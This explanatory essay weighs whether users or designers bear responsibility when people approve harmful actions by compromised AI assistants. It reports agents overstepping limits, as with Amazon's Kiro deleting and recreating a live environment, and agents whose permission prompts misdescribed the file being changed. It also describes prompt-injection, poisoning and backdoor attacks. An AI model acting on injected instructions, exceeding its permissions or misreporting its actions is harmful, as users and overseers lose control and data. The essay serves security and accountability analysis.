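# Blaming Users or Blaming Design When People Trust Compromised AI Assistants

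## How an assistant is compromised, and what it means to blame someone

An AI assistant is a program that carries out requests made in ordinary language. It relies on a large language model, a system that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue the text it is given. Many assistants now also run commands, edit files and send messages. These assistants are called AI agents, and *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines an agent as a language model combined with ordinary software that lets it use outside tools. A third party can steer an agent into acting against its user, who often approves the harmful step. People disagree about who should be held responsible for the result.

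An invented case shows how this happens. A clerk in the accounts office of a wholesale firm tells the office assistant to go through her inbox and deal with whatever is waiting. One email looks like a routine note from a supplier, but it also contains text that she can't see and the assistant can read. The text tells the assistant to send the firm's customer list, including bank details, to an outside address. The assistant then shows her a request to send a file, with buttons for Approve and Reject. She clicks Approve. Within a week, money is missing from several customers' accounts.

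### How outsiders steer an assistant

The clerk's assistant was compromised by prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in content that an assistant reads, and the assistant follows them as if its user had given them. Fortune (2025) described the same attack using web pages instead of email, with invisible text that could direct an agent to share a user's emails or empty a bank account.

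The weakness comes from how language models work, as David C explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025. In SQL injection, an older attack, someone types a database command into, say, the name field of a web form, and the database runs it. Programmers solved this by passing the entry to the database in a separate slot whose contents are never treated as a command. A language model has no such slot. It receives the clerk's request and the supplier's email as one stream of text, from which it predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. Developers can train a model to give the user's instructions priority, or mark the email as data. Both measures help, but neither reliably stops an attack. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a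 confused deputy is a program tricked into using its special privileges for someone who lacks them.

David C doubts that anyone will ever fully cure the problem, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said much the same that month about its own browser agent. Defences have improved, though. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives results from an outside testing firm that made 720 attempts in realistic scenarios. None succeeded against three of Anthropic's Claude models with their safeguards on, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model in a comparable mode. But the attacks had been developed against an older Claude model, and a real attacker can target the current one. Attacks have also become more convincing. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective ones now resemble scams aimed at people, with a plausible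 office email instead of a crude command. One such email, which outside researchers reported in 2025, worked half the time in testing. Filters usually miss these messages because detecting one is about as hard as detecting a lie.

An attacker can also start much earlier. Poisoning means planting malicious material in the data on which developers train a model, or in the stores from which an assistant retrieves information. Much training text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish, so the risk depends heavily on how much an attacker would have to plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a behaviour, though 100 were not. For the largest model,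 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The planted behaviour was only a nuisance, making the model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, showed for the first time that the same route can lead an agent to run an attacker's commands on its user's machine. They poisoned 0.1% of the initial training text, and the planted behaviour survived when they turned the models into agents using only clean data. With the more effective of two triggers, their largest model, which had 4 billion parameters, produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on about 92% of test requests. Without the trigger, it behaved normally and matched a clean model on tests of ability. Models of that size are small by current standards, and 0.1% of a training set is a lot of text to plant. But the attack's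 success rate rose with model size, and it did not fall to zero even with one two-hundredth as much poisoned text. If the clerk's firm had used such an agent, there would have been no odd email to find.

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers can also tamper with an agent's memory or tools. An assistant is compromised when a third party has steered it against its user, whatever the method.

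### The Approve button

Before a compromised assistant can do harm, the user often sees a permission prompt, a request to approve or reject an action before the agent takes it. According to OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*, the company's agents often ask before important actions such as sending an email or completing a purchase, and users should then check the details. OpenAI also advises against very broad instructions because they make it easier for hidden text to mislead the agent, and the clerk's "deal with whatever is waiting" is an instruction of this kind.

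Approval prompts are a nuisance, so vendors also offer auto-approval, which lets an agent act without asking each time. Anthropic's documentation for its programming agent, Claude Code, describes a manual mode, in which the user approves a command once or from then on, and an auto mode, in which a separate model reviews actions instead of the user. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most Claude apps. One reason it gave was that users had been approving 97% of the prompts they saw. Anthropic acknowledges that most of those prompts were probably for safe, routine commands, so the figure alone does not show that users were careless.

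Whether the clerk sees a box therefore depends on the product and its settings, which can be misleading. When Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026, they found that Claude sometimes acted without asking even when set to "Needs approval", in one case creating an email draft. ChatGPT's agent mode works in a remote browser, where they could not set permissions.

Li and colleagues, who ran an experiment with 303 people on this kind of deception, argue that the clerk's mistake differs from falling for phishing in the user's frame of mind. In phishing, a criminal writes to the victim and tricks her into handing something over, so she is judging a message she did not ask for, from someone she does not know. The clerk has handed over a job and is waiting for it to be finished. In the paper's terms, her question has changed from "Is this safe?" to "Is this done?" The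 attacker deceives the assistant, which then brings the deception to her as part of her own work. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking it oneself, also makes her more likely to accept it. The standard advice about checking the sender is little use here, because the request really does come from her own assistant.

The contrast has limits, because the permission prompt briefly puts the clerk back in a position to block the action. If the prompt shows the file's name and an unfamiliar address, she has some evidence to judge by. But she is judging a step in a task she set, and she may never have opened the email that led to it.

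### Who could have stopped it

The attacker could have chosen not to target the firm. Of the other four parties, the model developer could have trained the model harder to ignore instructions from strangers. The application maker decides what the assistant can do while it reads strangers' mail. David C relays a simple and appealing rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. Under that rule, the assistant could have summarised the supplier's email but could not have sent a file in response to it, whatever the hidden text contained. The employer chose the product, gave it access to the customer list and could have restricted its settings. The clerk could have given a narrower instruction or read the box. Sometimes one company fills two of these roles, as OpenAI does when it builds ChatGPT on its own models.

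Official advice divides the work unevenly. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* reports that the NCSC addressed its call to designers, builders and operators. That call does not include users, which is natural in guidance for professionals, whereas OpenAI's advice gives users several things to do.

A vendor decides in its threat model which attacks its product should withstand and which it leaves to others. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* covered a dispute over one such decision in February 2026. LayerX, a browser security company, had reported that outside content could take over a computer through add-ons for Anthropic's desktop assistant. Anthropic declined to act, saying the flaw "falls outside our current threat model" because users choose which add-ons to install and what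 to permit them. A spokesperson added that the attack worked only if the user had let these tools run without prompts. LayerX's Roy Paz replied that the assistant is useful only with deep access, and called for a "shared responsibility" model that would settle who secures which layer. VentureBeat reported another refusal on similar grounds and interpreted Anthropic's position as treating the user's decision to trust as the security boundary.

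Anthropic has a point about people who install powerful tools and then switch off the prompts. Its reasoning applies less well to the clerk, because her employer chose the software and she did get a prompt. A vendor could still reply that she approved the transfer. A threat model defines only what the vendor commits to defend, and it does not bind a court. Some designers never write one. Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 permission systems, mostly from research papers, and six had no threat model.

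### Cause, blame and payment

"Whose fault was it?" conflates who caused the harm, who deserves blame for it and who must pay. Porter, Ryan and colleagues separate these questions in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), using a scheme that goes back to the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. The scheme distinguishes causal, moral, legal and role responsibility, the last meaning the duties that come with a position. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on human-AI military teams, expresses role responsibility with a question from the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI: "Whose duty was it (or is it) to do something about this?"

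Cause is the easiest to establish, but it does the least to settle who is to blame. Courts in the English-speaking world usually start from the "but-for" test, under which a person is a cause of a harm if it would not have happened without their act. If the clerk had clicked Reject, the file would not have been sent, so she is a cause. So are the attacker, the employer who connected the assistant to the customer list, and the maker who let it send files while reading strangers' mail. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains, when several acts were each necessary for a harm, the law commonly holds each actor liable for all of it.

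A later human act can break the chain of causation and relieve earlier actors of responsibility, but only if the later actor was highly culpable, which usually means acting on purpose. The attacker's conduct meets that standard, while a careless click does not. Since the attack came after the design and deployment, the maker and the employer could argue that it relieves them of responsibility. That argument would be difficult because the legal limits on causation also depend on what a defendant could foresee, and vendors have publicly described this attack for years.

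On Porter and colleagues' account, a person is morally responsible for a harm only if she could realistically have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen what would follow, and she deserves blame only if she also fell short of a duty or a standard of care. The attacker meets every condition. The clerk could have clicked Reject, so she had some control, but what she could foresee depends on what the box showed her. She could foresee harm much more easily from "Send customer list to an unknown address?" than from "Send the requested file?" Porter and colleagues also hold that a duty should be practically achievable for the person who has it, and careful review of each box may not be if the firm expects her to clear eighty in a morning. They warn that the nearest human tends to be blamed anyway, because that person's failure to step in is the most visible part of what happened.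 The assistant is not blamed, since in their view it is neither a moral agent nor a legal person.

Someone who did nothing blameworthy may still have to pay. Under vicarious liability, an employer may have to compensate the customers for its clerk's negligence even if the employer itself took all reasonable care. Strict product liability can hold the maker of a defective product liable without proof that the maker was careless. The attacker owes the customers full compensation but will probably never pay, because nobody can find him. So in the clerk's case, all five parties may be among the causes and the attacker may deserve most of the blame, but the wholesale firm pays. Who pays still depends partly on blame, because vicarious liability requires a wrong by the employee. If the clerk acted reasonably, the customers must look for a failing by the firm itself or turn to the maker.

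People tend to take one of three positions in disputes over such cases. Some hold the user responsible, arguing that she chose to delegate the task and had the last clear chance to refuse. Others blame the designer, on the grounds that anyone who builds an assistant that strangers can steer, and then relies on a busy person to notice when they do, has built the failure into the system. A third group would hold liable whoever could have prevented the harm with the least effort or expense, even if that party did nothing blameworthy.

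## The case for holding users responsible

The case for holding users responsible is stronger for a software developer who installs a programming agent on his own computer than for the clerk, whose employer chose the assistant and connected it to the customer list. The developer picked the product, decides what it may do without asking, and chooses the files it works on. He also benefits, since the agent saves him hours of work. If he downloads a stranger's project that turns out to be malicious, opens it with the agent and approves whatever the agent proposes, he made every decision that let it in.

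### Choice, permission and carelessness

Vendors rely on this reasoning in their documentation. In August 2026, under the heading "User responsibility", Anthropic told Claude Code users that the program had only the permissions they granted it and that they were "responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approval." Some users take the same view. Product Talk's *How to Use Claude Code Safely*, a guide for non-technical readers, includes the rule "You are responsible for putting guardrails on Claude" and advises readers to refuse any request they are unsure about.

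Users also know things the vendor can't find out, such as whether a colleague wrote the project or they came across it that morning, whether their computer holds anything worth stealing, and whether an odd-looking change is the one they asked for. A general-purpose tool can't make up for this missing knowledge by refusing risky actions, because a command that destroys one person's work is routine tidying for another. An agent that refused everything potentially harmful would be useless for programming. Someone has to make the final decision, and the owner of the computer has the best claim to make it. Most developers would resent a tool that overruled them on their own machines.

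Excusing users may also make them more careless. Economists use the term moral hazard for the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears the losses. If vendors paid for every mistake, a developer would have less reason to read a prompt, or to keep customer records off the computer where he tries out strangers' code. Careless users would then cause higher prices and more restrictive tools for everyone, including careful users.

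All this assumes that the user made the choices in question. A developer who left Claude Code in auto mode, now its usual default, was never asked to review the commands, so he can't be blamed for reviewing them badly. At most, he can be blamed for not turning the prompts back on.

### Answering for what one ships

Programmers had firm views on who is responsible for AI-written code well before most of these disputes with vendors. The maintainers of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, have made theirs into rules. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* bars AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that a contributor has the right to submit the code. A human must review everything the AI wrote, sign it and take "full responsibility for the contribution". The rules came out with Linux 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets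 Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*, which adds that contributors should also label patches that had AI help.

When contributors skip the checking, it falls to maintainers, who "waste too much time analyzing unverified reports and untested fixes", according to the Linux kernel documentation. Under the rules, an assistant that finds a bug must therefore try to reproduce it, and a person must send the report.

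Simon Willison, a programmer who writes often about AI tools, makes the same complaint about colleagues in *Your job is to deliver code you have proven to work* (2025). He describes junior engineers who hand over huge untested changes and expect reviewers to find the faults, which he calls "a dereliction of duty". His standard is stricter than careful reading. A developer should watch the change work, then supply an automated test that would fail without it. Willison puts this duty on people because a computer "can never be held accountable".

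That reason is a good one, because a maintainer who receives a patch can't inspect the contributor's assistant and has no contract with the company that made it. Maintainers can accept work from strangers because a named person will answer for the code. But the Linux rules settle only what a contributor owes the project, not what an AI company owes the contributor, and both duties can exist together. For example, a builder who has to answer to his client for a collapsed wall may still have a claim against the firm that sold him bad bricks.

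Reviewing code is also easier than answering a permission prompt. A developer can run and test a patch and come back to it later. A permission prompt interrupts a task, gives the developer only a line or two to judge by, and stops the work until they answer.

Even the easier duty has proved hard to keep. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, Willison (2026) admitted that he no longer reviewed every line his agents wrote, even for software that other people would use, and that he felt guilty about it. He compared this to a large company, where one team uses another's software without reading the code. The comparison bothered him because Claude Code, unlike a team, has no reputation to lose. He also saw an element of "normalization of deviance", in which people come to accept a shortcut because nothing has gone wrong yet.

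This is a problem for the moral hazard argument, because nobody had excused Willison. He had set the strict standard himself, in public, and within five months he was writing about how far he had moved from it. One man's account is thin evidence, and accountability may still slow this loss of caution. His growing trust was also reasonable as far as ordinary mistakes were concerned, because it rested on a long run of good results. Such a record is much less reliable when an attacker is involved. For example, the poisoned models that Hu and colleagues built behaved normally until the trigger appeared.

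### The GhostApproval dispute

The argument over users' responsibility became unusually explicit in July 2026, when the cloud security company Wiz published its findings on six programming agents. *GhostApproval* describes a flaw in which permission prompts named a harmless file while the agent changed a different one. Some of the six agents showed no prompt at all.

| Tool | What the user saw | Vendor's response by 8 July 2026 |
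|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | An Undo button, after the change | Released a fix in May |
| Augment | No request for approval | Acknowledged the report, then gave no update |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | A prompt naming the harmless file | Rejected the report |
| Cursor | A prompt naming the harmless file | Released a fix in June |
| Google Antigravity | A prompt naming the harmless file | Released a fix in May |
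| Windsurf | Accept and Reject buttons, after the change | Acknowledged the report, then gave no update |

Anthropic answered within a day of receiving the report in February. "This falls outside our current threat model," it wrote, in almost the same words it used that month about LayerX's report on its desktop assistant. It reasoned that the user has to confirm that he trusts the folder before a session starts, and that in the scenario Wiz described he then approved the edit. On this view, he consented twice and his judgement was at fault.

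Holding users responsible is more reasonable than it may first seem, because a tool that works inside a folder has to trust something. If the folder is hostile, any of its instructions, tests or scripts could be malicious. A developer who trusts the project will probably run its code sooner or later, and the attacker then no longer needs the agent. A more accurate prompt would block one route into the computer but leave others open.

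Wiz replied that informed consent requires accurate information. If the prompt names one file and the change goes to another, the consent is "formally present but substantively empty". The most damaging detail for Anthropic is that Claude Code had identified the real target in its written reasoning, but the prompt left it out. Showing it would have taken very little effort. Wiz's argument about the prompt seems to me the better one, even if Anthropic is right about the folder.

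Wiz, which sells a product that detects such attacks, left open whether spotting a malicious project is the user's job. It noted that "the majority of vendors" chose to fix the problem, though its own table shows that only three of the six had done so when it published. A vendor may also make an easy fix without accepting that it was responsible for the problem.

Wiz's and Anthropic's accounts of when Claude Code began warning users are hard to reconcile. Wiz lists version 2.1.42 as affected and reports that versions 2.1.173 and later reveal the real location and warn users before changing sensitive files. Anthropic at first declined to comment on whether Wiz's report had prompted the change. On 7 July, the day before publication, it told Wiz that this refusal had been an automatic reply. It said the warning had shipped in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before Wiz's report, after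 an internal review.

Anthropic's release notes date version 2.1.42 to 13 February, so by Anthropic's account the version that Wiz lists as affected should already have contained the warning. The notes for 2.1.32 don't mention one, though release notes can leave out small changes. *SymJack*, a report by another security company, Adversa AI, describes a similar flaw. Anthropic rejected that report too but later began showing the real location, while Google and Cursor declined to act.

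### Other companies that pointed to the user

Anthropic took the same position in a dispute over what it means to trust a folder. Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, from May 2026, covers four programming agents that could start programs supplied by a downloaded project as soon as the user confirmed that they trusted it. Those programs ran with the user's full access to the computer. According to Adversa AI's paraphrase, Anthropic replied that trusting the folder means consenting to the project's whole configuration, including any programs it starts.

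In October 2025, Anthropic applied this rule against itself by patching a related flaw that let such programs start before the user had answered. Its position is therefore more than a way to reject reports, since the company takes responsibility for what happens before the click and holds the user responsible for what happens after it. Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may put the boundary there but objects to the question on the screen, "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" An earlier version had warned that the project could run code and offered to open it with the extra programs switched off.

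Cursor's maker responded similarly to another report, according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that collects vendors' replies to the security company OX: "By design. User must click accept". LangChain, which makes a toolkit for building AI applications, instead held "the application author" responsible. Each company assigned responsibility to the next party in a chain that ends with the user.

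In 2025 the security company FireTail reported that Gemini, Google's assistant, could pick up instructions written in characters invisible to people, for instance in an email the user had asked it to summarise. Google replied that the attack "can only result in social engineering", according to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*. Social engineering means tricking a person instead of breaking into a system. Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) and TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* both interpreted this reply as leaving responsibility with the end user, though that is their wording and not a quotation from Google.

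Google has a point if the assistant merely produces a misleading summary, because the harm depends on the user believing and acting on it. But the hidden text affects the assistant first, and users can't be suspicious of text they can't see. A defence was also possible, since BGR reports that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted the attack in FireTail's tests, while DeepSeek and Grok had the same weakness as Gemini. No company has consistently been on one side of these disputes. Google fixed the GhostApproval flaw but declined to fix this one, and Anthropic's assistant withstood the hidden characters.

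Amazon blamed a user who was its own employee for an outage that involved no attacker. In December 2025, a service that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending failed in one region. The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to GeekWire's summary of a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Amazon's own programming agent, Kiro, make changes, and it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon responded in February 2026 that the cause was "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", and that the same issue could arise with "any developer tool (AI powered or not)".

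No engineer deleted the environment by hand, as Gizmodo pointed out, though one with the same access could have. The argument that users choose their tools is also weaker here than usual, because Gizmodo reports that Amazon steered its staff towards Kiro and away from rival products. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon's leaders set a goal of 80 percent weekly use and tracked adoption closely. After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, so it evidently saw more to correct than one person's mistake.

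Amazon stretched the term "user error" further in a later statement about outages on its shopping site. In one incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called this a user error and said the cause was "unrelated to AI", while conceding that its own systems had let the error spread too far. The engineer could have checked the advice, but the cause still seems related to AI because the advice came from an AI tool.

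### What a user must know before approval counts

These companies mostly argue that users are responsible for the consequences because they consented. In ordinary life, consent does make people responsible, but only for what they agreed to. A patient who signs a form for an operation on her left knee hasn't agreed to one on her right. SecurityWeek made this point in legal terms about TrustFall, calling it "debatable whether uninformed consent is legal consent".

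Approval transfers responsibility to users only if, while they can still refuse, they have a fair chance to know what the action is, what it will affect and how far the permission extends. If the request arose from a stranger's material, they also need some sign of that. They don't need to know that an attack is under way, because nobody knowingly approves one and requiring that knowledge would excuse everybody. If the prompt stated the facts plainly and users had time to read them, they are responsible for not knowing them, even if they never read the prompt.

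The test covers only facts that the vendor can reasonably show and that would change a sensible person's answer, so an approval can pass even though nobody understands everything a program does. In GhostApproval, the real location of the file would have been enough. The extent of a permission can matter as much. In Claude Code's manual mode, the boundary around the project folder is only a prompt, as Anthropic's documentation explains. A command that the user approves can write anywhere his account can, even if he thinks he is approving a change to one folder.

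Users who knowingly turn off the prompts pass the test most clearly. According to Adversa AI, when a project's settings would put Claude Code into a mode that skips permission prompts, a red warning appears with "No, exit" preselected. A developer who changes that answer and carries on has accepted the risk in any ordinary sense, especially if he keeps valuable data on the same machine. The Linux contributor who signs code without reading it also passes, because he could have read the code and he knew what his signature meant.

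GhostApproval mostly fails to support holding users responsible. Three of the tools named the wrong file, and the other three changed the file first or never asked, so users hadn't consented to the actual change. Anthropic can still point to the user's earlier decision to trust the folder, which does count against someone who trusted a stranger's project without looking at it. But that decision doesn't cover everything that followed, because the dialog that Adversa AI quotes states that Claude Code will be able to work on files "here", and the change in GhostApproval was made somewhere else. If the warning was already on the screen, as Anthropic's dates imply, a user who clicked past it would bear much more of the responsibility. The unresolved question about version numbers therefore affects how much blame users deserve, as well as the two companies' reputations.

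In TrustFall the answer depends on the product. Gemini's programming agent listed the project's programs by name, which gave a careful reader "something to inspect", according to Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*. That came closest to passing, although a name needn't reveal what a program will do. Cursor's tool gave a general warning without listing the programs. Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot asked only whether the user trusted the folder, and all four tools preselected yes. When Claude Code ran unattended on a server that tests new code, no dialog appeared, so only the person who set up the server could have consented.

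Users can't be held responsible for missing Google's hidden characters, since they had nothing to read. Kiro is the hardest case to judge. Amazon's engineers were experts working on their own company's systems, and GeekWire reports that a senior employee told the Financial Times the outages were "entirely foreseeable". Whoever set the access controls could have checked them, so people inside Amazon are responsible. The engineer who ran the tool may not be, since they perhaps neither set those controls nor had much say in using Kiro.

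## The case for holding designers responsible

An engineer who runs an agent at work often has little say over what it can access, and the clerk had none. Other people decided that her assistant could send files while it read strangers' email, and they wrote the text in the box she clicked. People who hold designers responsible start from those decisions. In *Stop Trying to Fix the User*, the security writer Bruce Schneier argues that usable security means "creating security that works, given (or despite) what people do". He thinks nobody can train people not to click suspicious links after two decades of teaching them that links are there to be clicked.

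### Passwords, encryption and effort

Researchers first made this case about passwords. For *Users Are Not the Enemy*, Adams and Sasse (1999) collected 139 questionnaires, about half from a technology company, and interviewed 30 people there and at a construction company. Security departments tended to think that people who chose weak passwords or wrote them down were careless by nature. Half the respondents wrote theirs down, but employees blamed the rules. One said he had to write his password down because the company made him change it every month.

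Both companies had also stopped issuing passwords and let staff invent their own, usually without telling them what made a password strong. One employee thought a wife's maiden name would be hard for a stranger to guess. Left to judge for themselves, people often rated customer databases as less sensitive than personnel files. A clerk whose firm has never told her which files are sensitive could easily make the same mistake.

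Adams and Sasse found that most people were security-conscious when they could see a reason to be. Employees at the construction company, where the threats were obvious, took exemplary care of their own passwords. The same person may therefore be careful in one workplace and careless in another, and managers control much of the difference. This weakens the case for blaming careless users, although the evidence comes partly from people's own accounts of themselves, which are probably flattering. It also doesn't excuse everybody, since one interviewee admitted to using colleagues' passwords for certain transactions so that those colleagues would take the blame if anything went wrong.

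In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, Whitten and Tygar (1999) watched people use PGP 5.0, a program for encrypting and signing email. They chose it because its interface was good by ordinary standards. Twelve experienced email users played the coordinator of a political campaign and had 90 minutes to send a secret itinerary to five colleagues. Only four signed and encrypted it correctly. Three accidentally sent the secret unencrypted, and one of them seemed to believe that the program had encrypted it for him. The sender has to encrypt each message with the recipient's key, but seven people used only their own, so nobody else could have read what they sent.

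These people had the manual, a clear task and plenty of time, so carelessness is a poor explanation. The test didn't include a better design, so it can't show how much one would have helped. It does show that a product can look friendly and still leave most newcomers unable to protect themselves.

Whitten and Tygar also say that security software is usable if its users reliably know which security tasks they need to perform, can work out how to perform them, avoid dangerous errors, and are comfortable enough to keep using it. A permission prompt does well on the first requirement because it interrupts the user for a decision. It fails the second if it leaves out information she needs to decide, as the GhostApproval prompts did. A product fails the fourth if it shows so many prompts that people switch them off.

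Whitten and Tygar acknowledge that design can't remove every choice. Software can secure a connection automatically, but it can't work out which files someone wants to share, because only that person knows. Agents have the same limit, so designers are responsible for which decisions reach the clerk and what she can see when she makes them, but not for every answer she gives.

Each extra decision also adds to the burden on users. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees at two companies about why they did or didn't follow security rules. They concluded that organisations should manage compliance like money, since people comply only up to a point and then comply less. *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides that draws on this work, lists delay, mental effort and having to restart a task among the burdens that people weigh,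 and adds that the sense of burden builds up from one task to the next. *Comply or die is dead* reports that another set of interviews, with 126 employees, again identified conflict with productive work as a reason for breaking the rules.

A designer therefore can't judge a permission prompt on its own, because other security chores may already have used up the clerk's patience. The budget is a useful metaphor, but interviews can't measure a person's limit, so designers can't use it to work out how many prompts are too many.

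The designer may understand the risk little better than the user does. In *Developers are Not the Enemy!* (2016), which is an argument about design and not an experiment, Green and Smith extended the case to programmers who build applications from security components that other people wrote. They thought experts were now treating these programmers much as they had once treated users, and wanted components that a busy engineer could use safely without being a cryptographer. The German university H-BRS (2016), which turned their recommendations into a list of guidelines, notes that most such developers would struggle to explain to a user what had gone wrong, and calls writing a good warning "an art".

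A small firm that builds an office assistant on another company's model writes the permission prompt, but the model's developer probably knows far more about how attackers steer the model. LangChain responded to a security report by holding "the application author" responsible, which may therefore be no fairer than blaming the user.

### What a minute of attention costs

Most of this research treats ignored security advice as a sign that the advice is too hard to follow. Herley (2009) argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that ignoring it is often rational. Everyone who follows a piece of advice spends time on it every day, but it benefits only the few who would otherwise have become victims.

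His main example was the advice to read web addresses carefully in order to spot phishing sites. About 180 million American adults were online, and he valued their time at twice the minimum wage, or $14.50 an hour. If each of them spent one minute a day reading addresses, the yearly cost would be:

180 million × $14.50 × 365 ÷ 60 ≈ $15.9 billion

Herley and a colleague had estimated that phishing cost Americans $60 million a year. Even if the daily minute prevented every theft, it would cost about 265 times as much as it saved. The losses came to 33 cents per user. Herley calculated that this is worth 2.6 minutes at the minimum wage, so phishing advice that takes longer than that per year isn't worth following. At the doubled wage he used to calculate the cost of the daily minute, the limit would be about 1.4 minutes.

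Victims lose time as well as money. Herley estimated that 0.37% of users fell for phishing each year and assumed that each spent ten hours recovering. That averages 2.22 minutes a year per user, worth $96 million in total. Even when this is added to the stolen money, the daily minute costs roughly 100 times as much as it could save.

He was even harsher about browser warnings about faulty security certificates. Phishing sites rarely used certificates, so almost every warning was about a legitimate site, and he could find no evidence that one had ever saved anybody from harm.

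Herley didn't claim that security advice is worthless, and he complained that nobody had good data on how often most attacks succeed. His users also had unusually little to lose because American banks generally refunded stolen money. An agent's user may have no such guarantee. The $60 million in losses reflects the care people were already taking, and phishing losses would grow if nobody ever looked at a web address. That figure is a good argument against asking users for another minute, but it doesn't show that their existing caution is wasted.

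The same comparison can be made for permission prompts, here with invented numbers. Suppose that a developer sees 40 prompts a day and that reading one properly takes 15 seconds longer than clicking it away. That adds up to ten minutes a day, or about 38 hours over 230 working days, which costs $2,300 at $60 an hour. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 200 chance each year that an attack will produce a harmful prompt, that approving it would cost $50,000, and that careful reading would catch half of the attacks that a careless click lets through. The expected saving is:

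1/200 × $50,000 × 1/2 = $125

Reading every prompt would then cost about 18 times what it saved. To break even, the developer could spend less than one extra second on each. Changing one number at a time gives different answers:

| Illustrative case | Prompts a day | Loss from a successful attack | Yearly cost of reading | Expected yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many prompts | 40 | $50,000 | $2,300 | $125 |
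| Few prompts | 2 | $50,000 | $115 | $125 |
| Many prompts, high stakes | 40 | $1 million | $2,300 | $2,500 |

With two prompts a day, careful reading is just about worth the time, provided the harmful request is still one of them. The improvement comes entirely from the design, since the developer is no more diligent than before. The last row supports the case for blaming users, because someone whose mistake could cost $1 million should read all 40 prompts. An employer who wants that should allow time for it.

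Any count of these losses has to include other people's. The clerk might save herself effort by clicking quickly, but her firm's customers would still lose their money, so a choice that is rational for her can wrong them.

The table also leaves out some benefits of reading. Users who read prompts can catch an agent's ordinary mistakes, such as deleting the wrong folder, and experienced users can skim routine prompts and study only those that look odd. But this works only if harmful prompts look odd. The misleading GhostApproval prompts didn't, so by Herley's reasoning even one second spent reading them was wasted.

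### Errors and the conditions behind them

Safety researchers had been having a similar argument about hospitals, aircraft and power stations. The psychologist James Reason (2000), in *Human error*, contrasted two ways of explaining accidents. The person approach attributes them to workers' forgetfulness, carelessness or poor motivation, and managers who adopt it turn to posters, retraining, discipline and threats. The system approach assumes people will make mistakes even in the best organisations. After an accident, its followers ask why the defences failed and try to change the conditions in which people work.

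Reason compared a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes briefly line up. Some holes are active failures, which are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system. Others come from latent conditions, which designers and managers create through earlier decisions and which may lie dormant for years. The clerk's click was the active failure. The latent conditions included an assistant that could send files while reading strangers' mail, its access to the customer list, and perhaps a vague prompt and a morning with eighty prompts to clear. All of these conditions would remain if the firm replaced her.

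He thought the person approach survived partly because blaming an individual is "emotionally more satisfying than targeting institutions" and partly because it suits managers and lawyers. Vendors have a similar interest in blaming users, but that motive doesn't settle whether the clerk was at fault.

Reason's practical argument is more persuasive. Organisations learn about their weaknesses from people who report mistakes and near misses, and people who expect punishment keep quiet. A clerk who fears for her job may say nothing about an odd request she approved that morning, and the firm then loses hours it could have used to warn its customers. Reason still thought some mistakes deserved blame, and he wanted a "just culture" in which everyone understands which ones do. He cited a judgement that about 90% of quality lapses in aircraft maintenance were blameless, but that figure may not apply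 to people using AI agents.

Reason later gave frontline workers a larger part. In *Individual and Collective Mindfulness*, he discussed an 18-year-old patient who died after two junior doctors injected a cancer drug into his spine instead of a vein. Many safeguards had failed, and someone had put two drugs in one package although the hospital's rules required separate ones. The supervising doctor read the patient's name, the drug and the dose aloud from the syringe, but he didn't read the route and missed the warning on the label. He could reasonably have assumed that so many safeguards would not all fail at once. Someone who opens an assistant supplied by her employer makes much the same assumption.

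Reason concluded that nurses and junior doctors, who can rarely change the system, still need the skill to recognise a dangerous situation and the freedom to stop. Users could learn a similar skill. But he also saw a danger in depending on resourceful people. He described a study of 26 nurses in which 93% of their solutions to everyday problems were quick fixes that left the cause in place. Similarly, a careful user who rejects a strange request and carries on working protects herself, but the vendor may never hear about the fault.

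### The nearest human

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the tendency to blame the nearest human operator when an automated system fails, even though the operator had only limited control over it. This protects the technology's reputation. Elish named the tendency after a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash.

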